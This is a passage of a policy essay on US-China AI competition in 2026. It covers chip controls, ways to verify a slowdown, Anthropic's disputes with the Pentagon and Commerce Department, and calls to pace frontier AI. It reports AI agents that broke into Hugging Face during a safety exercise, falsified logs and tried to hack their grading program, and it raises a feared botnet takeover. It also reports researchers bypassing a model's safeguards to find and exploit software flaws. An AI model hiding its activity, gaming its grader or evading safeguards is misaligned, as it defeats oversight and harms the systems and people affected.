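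State media write partly to influence foreign readers, so these articles are poor evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. But the suspicion behind them is reasonable, because Washington has already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Amodei called for both chip restrictions and a slowdown in the same essay. Even a Chinese official who shared his fears about AI might wonder whether safety would become the next justification for holding China back.

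### Who in China shares the safety concerns?

Some Chinese officials describe the dangers of AI much as American laboratories do. A safety framework from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, lists among the dangers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments. The framework recommends, but does not require, that developers check safety during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

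Senior Chinese scientists raised similar concerns well before the 2026 talks. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a statement proposing red lines for AI. The statement was agreed at a meeting in Beijing, and one of its red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

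The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI reported by The Korea Times. Concordia also found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside at least one release in the past year. The May paper cited a lower share, three of 13, but the two counts cover different groups of companies. Anthropic acknowledges that more Chinese researchers and policy specialists now worry about AI safety, though it says this hasn't led to practices as good as those in American laboratories.

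Xi has combined concern about AI with opposition to American restrictions. In a July speech, he said the world must keep AI under human control and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". At the White House in September, he said the two countries should race to catch up with each other, not fight until one side wins, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry later called the AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

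Beijing therefore seems willing to discuss the loss of control over AI, but not to let America decide what safety requires. A two-year American lead may help in bargaining, but China started worrying about loss of control when it was only several months behind.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments revived official talks on AI safety about two years after the talks had stopped. Accounts differ on how much they settled when Trump visited Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they had agreed to launch a new round of talks. But The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that they had discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Former American officials told Chow that talks would help Washington learn about China's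 progress and vulnerabilities, a benefit that doesn't depend on trusting Beijing.

Relations over AI then became more hostile. In June, Washington cut off all foreign access to Mythos. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing rejected the accusation. Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's economic chief, He Lifeng, in New York and announced that the two countries had set up an AI dialogue.

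Xi's state visit to the United States went ahead from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an agreement on AI. The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House announced almost the same terms, but called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence", although Xinhua's list uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

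During the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. If he was right about China's position, both governments wanted to discuss the dangers without slowing down.

The incident channel could still be useful. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might mistake an accident for an American attack. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation.

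Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to warn each other about AI incidents, both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious ones. They would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo added that whether the channel between the governments survived would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that reports a dangerous incident may also reveal what its companies' models can do.

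On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Companies outside the United States would need licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese firms might use them remotely. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

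After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a Xinhua report that Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry hadn't mentioned any specific limits on military systems.

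This understanding follows one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers more kinds of military action but is harder to apply, because human involvement could mean that a commander approves every strike or only the start of an operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

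By early December relations were fairly calm. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials had met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe military encounters, but progress on a written agreement to prevent accidents was slow. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue held its planned separate session in November, or whether the incident channel is working.

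These events are evidence against the idea that chip controls make all cooperation impossible. They do little to support Anthropic's theory of leverage, because the American lead was still months rather than years and China gave up very little. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could support. Critics have the stronger case on agreements that would require China to give up more, but the two governments haven't publicly tried to negotiate one.

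### How could each side check the other?

A slowdown would need verification, so that each country could check that the other was keeping the agreement. In the calculation above, verification raises *t*, because a country is less likely to cheat if it expects inspectors to catch it. It also raises *d*, because a country loses less by having signed if it discovers the other's cheating early.

Some checks work from a distance. Satellites can find the largest data centres because they use a lot of electricity and take months to build. Records of chip sales give a rough idea of how many chips a country has. But neither method shows what the chips are doing. To find that out, inspectors need access to the buildings, the networks or the chips.

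With on-chip verification, manufacturers build some of the checks into the chips. For example, a chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip could also keep a tamper-resistant log of how many calculations it has done and how much data it has exchanged with other chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so the log could reveal a large undeclared training run.

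A developer could also show how it trained a model without handing the model over. During training, the chips would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. An inspector would later choose a stretch of the training at random, and the developer would repeat it on equipment both sides trusted. If the result matched the next fingerprint, the developer had probably described that stretch honestly.

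Inspectors could check a random sample of a country's declared chips instead of every one. If a share *f* of the declared chips is in violation of the rules and inspectors check *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of chips in violation and 300 checks, that chance is about 95 per cent. However, these checks wouldn't find chips that the country has hidden.

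Deciding what inspectors should look for is also becoming harder. Reinforcement learning looks a lot like ordinary customer use, so a treaty that limited only the largest training runs could miss much of it. Treaties that rely mainly on counting chips weaken as algorithms improve.

Ding warned that chip controls could do particular damage if on-chip verification became useful. He didn't explain why, but it's probably because these checks require chips both countries trust. If Chinese data centres ran on Nvidia chips, the two governments could agree on a verification feature for Nvidia to add. Controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, which American engineers can't easily examine.

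Export controls may also make China suspicious of the technology used to check compliance with a treaty. American officials could use a chip's location feature to catch smugglers, so Beijing might see the feature as foreign surveillance even if a treaty later applied it to both countries. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

But looser controls might not keep China on American chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, which they can buy under licence, because the country is developing its own chips. Past controls may have encouraged China to do so, but lifting them now wouldn't necessarily change its mind.

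Other checks could work with any country's chips. Inspectors could seal server racks, install cameras, or attach monitoring devices to the cables between machines. The two countries could design these devices together, so neither would have to trust equipment made by the other. They would still need to hide trade secrets and military work from the inspectors, which may be harder than building the devices.

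Somebody has to develop and test this technology before negotiators can rely on it. IFP wants the government testers at CAISI to help lead a consortium with industry that would build places to test the hardware, organise prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't require the other country's permission.

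### Could the two countries slow down together?

In January 2026, Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI. He thought AI had too much economic and military value, and that nobody could meaningfully enforce an agreement. By September he was calling for global pacing, which he said would require China's cooperation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in response to the January argument that it would be possible to verify and enforce a deal in which both sides slowed down. He thought the most useful deals would probably be much harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but still feasible. He thought a reasonable American government would strongly pursue such a deal, but he didn't expect governments to have the political will.

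Greenblatt suggested that some simpler agreements would be very easy to enforce. For example, each country could destroy a large share of its AI chips. The formula used earlier for the American lead gives a rough estimate of the delay. If both countries destroyed 90 per cent of their chips and built no more, the remaining chips could do the work of the original stock after about 15 months, assuming better methods cut the compute a model needs sixfold each year. At a 60-fold yearly rate, this would take about seven months. The delay would probably be longer in practice, because researchers also need chips to find better methods.

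Inspectors could easily confirm that a country had destroyed its declared chips. They would also have to check that it had no hidden chips and wasn't replacing those it had destroyed, which would mean monitoring chip factories for as long as the agreement lasted. Equal percentage cuts would preserve America's advantage in compute, which by one estimate is about seven to one, so China might insist that America destroy a larger share.

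Model theft could also undermine an agreement. Greenblatt thinks that AI companies' security is too weak to keep out the most capable attackers. If so, a country could stop training its own models and still obtain a rival's newest one. Better security would help make a slowdown credible and protect the American lead.

Greenblatt's reply is stronger on enforcement than on whether China would agree. Amodei's doubts are reasonable, but the two governments haven't publicly attempted a mutual slowdown, so he can't cite a failed negotiation. Greenblatt also objected that Amodei seemed to want democracies to use overwhelming power against authoritarian countries instead of offering those countries a share in a deal. He thought this would encourage them to race harder. Amodei did propose in 2024 that adversaries get a share of AI's benefits, but only once they gave up competing with the democracies.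 Beijing could easily see that as a demand for surrender.

IFP proposes a more limited approach, in which governments would first decide which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, governments would encourage them to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading the use of existing AI. IFP also wants Washington to use the dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

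An agreement to slow AI development only when a danger both countries had agreed on appeared would require less of China than an immediate slowdown, because neither country would have to change course before then. The danger thresholds might be hard to verify, since they would concern research inside companies as well as the number of chips in a building. The slowdown could also come too late if AI started to improve very quickly.

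Like Anthropic, IFP supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more leverage, so it shares much of Anthropic's view of how to bargain with China. But IFP also gives American negotiators something specific to propose, which Anthropic's May paper does not. The negotiators could begin with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described, before the two countries settle their dispute over chips.

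## Do Anthropic's business interests and American politics weaken its case?

Anthropic would profit from all three of the policies it asked for in May 2026, so its endorsement is weak evidence that they are good policies. That doesn't make its argument wrong. Doubts about American leadership damage its case more. Anthropic treats an American lead as a democratic one, yet in 2026 the American government blacklisted the company for limiting what the military could do with Claude, and later cut allied countries off from Anthropic's newest models with immediate effect.

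### What Anthropic would gain

Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Chinese laboratories offer cheaper substitutes. Tighter chip controls would hinder those laboratories without reducing Anthropic's sales, because Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them. Chips that can't go to China may also be easier for American companies to get.

A law against distillation attacks would protect Claude more directly. A rival that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research without paying for it, and can then undercut Anthropic on price. Anthropic describes the result as "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost". OpenAI has the same interest. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Robinson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions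 before 2028*, an article for The Register, that many people would suspect stopping distillation was Anthropic's chief motive for the May paper.

If the US government promoted American AI abroad, it would be promoting Anthropic's own products. In Anthropic's better scenario, Chinese AI firms can compete for foreign customers only in a few autocracies. Anthropic would benefit from having its cheapest competitors confined to so small a market. According to WYSO, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States in September of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", and Anthropic's scenario is fairly close to one.

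These gains would go to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic, so they wouldn't help it against its closest rivals. The company has also asked for rules that would bind it. In March 2025 it told the White House that the government should test AI models for national security risks. But Jones (2025) noted in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that this wouldn't change much for Anthropic. In June 2026 the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Commercial interest therefore explains the May paper better than it explains Anthropic's policy positions as a whole.

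### Nvidia and the live lobsters

Nvidia attacked Anthropic's case for export controls a year before the May 2026 paper. In spring 2025, Anthropic published a blog post supporting the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries and was due to take effect that May. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation, Fortune reported.

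Both stories had a basis in fact. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced them to a woman caught in 2022 with 200 processors in a false belly, and to two men found in 2023 smuggling graphics chips with live lobsters. But the woman was carrying CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, not the chips AI developers compete for. Nvidia also reasonably pointed out that AI hardware is large, heavy and delicate. The later charges over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers are much better evidence of smuggling on a scale that matters.

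Nvidia's interest is at least as direct as Anthropic's, since it loses the revenue from every chip it could have sold in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was praising Chinese technology while the company prepared for tighter restrictions, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's argument because of its financial interest would have to dismiss Nvidia's too.

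### Missing critics and pirated books

Jeffrey Ding was surprised that the May paper had caused so little debate in its first two weeks. In ChinAI, he suggested this was because many of the people best qualified to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. Those already there, he wrote, include several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the chip controls before he joined the company, is one of these former officials.

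Ding gives no numbers, and there are more ordinary explanations for the silence. Some experts may have agreed with Anthropic, and two weeks is a short time to write a careful reply. But silence is poor evidence of agreement when people have a financial reason not to criticise a company. Ding's observation is useful for that reason, although it can't show that anything in the May paper is false.

Ding's remark about Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement raises the question of hypocrisy. The company agreed to pay roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million pirated books. Robinson similarly complained that AI companies train on other people's work and then accuse China of copying theirs.

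The comparison is fairly close, because in both cases a company allegedly took something by forbidden means and used it to build a commercial product. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained its copies of books, not whether AI developers may train on books at all. In its complaint about distillation, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to get their material. Anthropic can answer that it has at least paid, and that people can object to distillation without approving of piracy.

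### What a motive can and can't show

Anthropic's record gives some reason to think it believes what it says. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their operations in other countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Giving up that revenue isn't perfect evidence of sincerity, because some of the customers it turned away might have used Claude to train competing models.

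The timing of Anthropic's views is better evidence. Dario Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from America's adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic then supported stronger controls in March 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia took a different position. Anthropic already had a business to protect, but it had much less to gain from them than it did after Chinese models improved, or after it went public in November 2026.

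Even a sincere company can persuade itself of what suits it, so sincerity doesn't settle how much weight to give its opinion. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's argument is right. If Anthropic would make the argument 90 per cent of the time when it was right and only 30 per cent when it was wrong, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to 75 per cent. If commercial interest would lead the company to make the argument 90 per cent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

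On these assumptions, a motive removes the reason to take Anthropic's word but doesn't make the conclusion less likely than it was before. The reader still has to examine the argument, which people fail to do when they reject the May paper because it serves Anthropic's interests.

Anthropic's motives matter most where outsiders can't check its claims. Anthropic itself counted the fraudulent accounts and estimated how much its defences had reduced distillation, and it redacted much of METR's evidence about how quickly AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. There is more reason for caution about these claims than about China's shortage of chips, which other researchers have measured, or the dangers of a close race, which they have at least modelled.

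Anthropic's commercial motive is also a reason to look for omissions, because an interested party can mislead people without writing anything untrue. Amodei's earlier plan depended on common rules for American laboratories, which the May paper leaves out. Those rules would have restricted Anthropic, while the policies in the paper would restrict its Chinese competitors. Anthropic may have left the rules out to keep the paper short or to suit a Republican administration, but someone who suspected a commercial motive would have predicted the omission.

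### The Pentagon's blacklisting

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is probably the strongest evidence that the company doesn't always put its financial interests first. The dispute also makes it harder to assume that American control of AI would be democratic.

The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company thought that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't constrain military action, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge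 blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported.

The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) says the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Hegseth's decision required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, at risk. Anthropic's executives said the total cost could reach billions of dollars.

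The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security, only days before he called it a threat.

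On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing things government users had asked for. It accepted the Pentagon's fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

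The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it. On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Yet the military had used the company's models to support operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed.

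Anthropic published the May paper during this fight. It credited Department of War officials with drawing attention to distillation attacks but didn't mention that their department had blacklisted the company.

The Pentagon can also make a democratic argument. In the May paper, Anthropic wrote that responsibility for the rules governing AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". Michael could argue that he was defending this principle when he celebrated the September ruling and said that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". He could point out that an elected government had decided what its armed forces needed and a supplier had refused.

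The best answer is that refusing to buy from a company is different from punishing it. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could try to drive other customers away from one that had criticised it. The Pentagon also refused to let a supplier rule out mass surveillance, but that doesn't show it was planning any.

The dispute partly supports Anthropic's view of the two political systems, since it is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory suing the People's Liberation Army in open court and winning. But Anthropic won only one of its two cases, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. American institutions gave the company a fair chance to resist, but they did not settle whether a safety restriction can make an American company a security threat.

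### The June order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

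The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese competitor's model already had.

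Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government staff to help with testing and earlier access to its most capable models. On 26 June, officials let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

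Anthropic didn't object to the government having such a power. It wanted Congress to create a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and said this order met none of those standards. Officials could reply that they had to act quickly on an uncertain threat, and they did lift the order within three weeks. The episode also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's claim that governments hesitate to restrain their own companies when a rival is close behind, since Washington took one of America's best models off the market when the country's lead was only several months.

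### Would an American lead be a democratic one?

In the May paper, Anthropic alternates between calling for a lead for "democracies" and a lead for the United States. It names companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands that help make advanced chips. But in its better scenario, all the frontier laboratories are in the United States. Other democracies supply the equipment and buy the models, and Anthropic doesn't say how they would share control of those models.

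The day after Anthropic published its call, Robinson wrote that many countries, especially in Europe, see both American and Chinese supremacy in AI as a threat to democracy. He also doubted that the Trump administration would be a reliable partner for Anthropic's plan, because the administration had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

European countries would struggle to do without American AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, countries outside the United States and China have only about 10 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance between them. Europe had announced about $47 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, while American companies planned to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026 alone.

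The June order confirmed a long-standing European worry that the United States could cut off access to AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported these reactions and called the order the first effective use of an American "kill switch" over AI.

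This weakens Anthropic's argument about allies. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to make America a more attractive partner, which would enlarge the coalition and strengthen the lead further. But a lead over China is usually also a lead over Europe. The further ahead American models are, the worse the alternatives would be for a country that lost access to them, and the more Washington could demand in return for continued access. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

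The order also undermined Anthropic's request that Washington promote American AI abroad. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign governments and companies might conclude they shouldn't build their future on American AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticised the assumption that governments will "readily trade sovereignty" for technology that America controls.

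It could even add competitors to the race. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the order by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. If allied governments agree with him, American efforts to control frontier AI could weaken their safety policies, even if China does nothing.

This doesn't mean that Europeans would prefer a Chinese lead. The politicians Nolan quoted mostly wanted Europe to build its own models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said he doesn't want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world", which is an objection to American as well as Chinese dominance. A country can reasonably trust the United States more than China and still not want to depend on either.

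Amodei had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democratic governments might turn AI on their own citizens, and wanted limits on what they may do with it. Anthropic acted on that view by setting two conditions in the Pentagon talks, and it kept to them at considerable cost. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the company ignores abuses by its own government, but a weaker one to the fear that an American lead would put great power in the wrong hands. A contract restricts only one company's models, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier that accepts its terms. If the military may use AI for anything lawful, the limits have to come from Congress, and Anthropic didn't ask Congress for any in the May paper.

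A lead could also outlast the government that secured it. Anthropic wanted the lead by 2028, but Americans will elect a new president that November, so nobody in 2026 could know who would inherit it. The May paper's argument depends on American institutions restraining that president. Their record in 2026 was mixed, since one court restrained the government and another mostly deferred to it.

The comparison with China still favours Anthropic's case. A government that loses in court, and that politicians and newspapers can attack openly, is less dangerous than one that faces none of this. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports attaching conditions to an American lead, such as legal limits on domestic surveillance and a fair process for deciding when to cut off foreign users, much more strongly than it supports letting China catch up.

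Allies would also need some computing power of their own for the lead to belong to democracies in general. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the European Union pool its capacity with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. This would be difficult by 2028. The European Commission's plan, announced nine days before the June order, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years.

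## Can Anthropic call for a lead and a slowdown at the same time?

The two demands are compatible in principle. American companies that are ahead of Chinese ones can slow down by up to the length of their lead without falling behind, and chip controls could lengthen that lead. In practice, the American lead in late 2026 was probably too short to cover the delay that Dario Amodei thinks safety work needs. His critics also doubt that Anthropic would slow down much even with a longer lead.

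### From an option to pause to a call for pacing

On 4 June 2026, three weeks after the May paper, Anthropic published a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of its own research the company had handed over to AI. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. In one recurring test, Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

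People at Anthropic still chose which problems to work on. But Favaro and Clark thought recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready. They worried that rare faults in existing models might compound as models built their successors, until people lost control.

They concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expected to take part if all this existed. One company could easily pause alone, but that would mainly change which company was in front.

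Neither of Anthropic's May scenarios had included an agreement to slow down, but the company now wanted to help make one possible. Favaro and Clark asked only for the ability to pause, so Fortune (2026) overstated their request when it reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

Critics attacked the report from opposite sides. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic "you want the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thought the company didn't want a pause and was talking about one to attract attention before going public.

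On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison, a programmer and blogger, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed alongside ordinary staff. Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and stressed that it called for preparing to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown.

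Amodei took that further step on 12 September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had thought it untenable to slow the technology substantially, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei was alarmed that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

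He also explained why he hadn't supported the calls for a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't do much to deceive people or act on their own, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models showed enough dangerous behaviour to study. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk.

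His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access to its offices and systems, much like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
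3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step resembles the part of Amodei's earlier plan that Anthropic had left out of the May paper. With it, his argument again included a way to use a lead to improve safety.

### How much slowing does a lead allow?

Amodei ties the second step to China. As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

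If American laboratories worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month. A 6-month lead would last a year, and American laboratories would end that year 6 months behind where they would otherwise have been. An 18-month lead would last three years and allow an 18-month delay. Stopping completely would use up the lead in half the time but produce the same delay, because the total delay before China catches up equals the initial lead.

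Amodei wants an extra year or two, which an 18-month lead could provide but a 6-month lead could not. In November he wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own estimate, then, the rule would usually allow less than a year's delay, and even that would use up the whole American lead.

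The example also assumes that everyone knows how long the lead is. Independent estimates in late 2026 mostly ranged from four to nine months. If the US government relied on a nine-month estimate and slowed American companies by that much when the true lead was four months, China would end up five months ahead. A careful government would therefore plan for the bottom of the range. A three-month error would use up half of a six-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month one.

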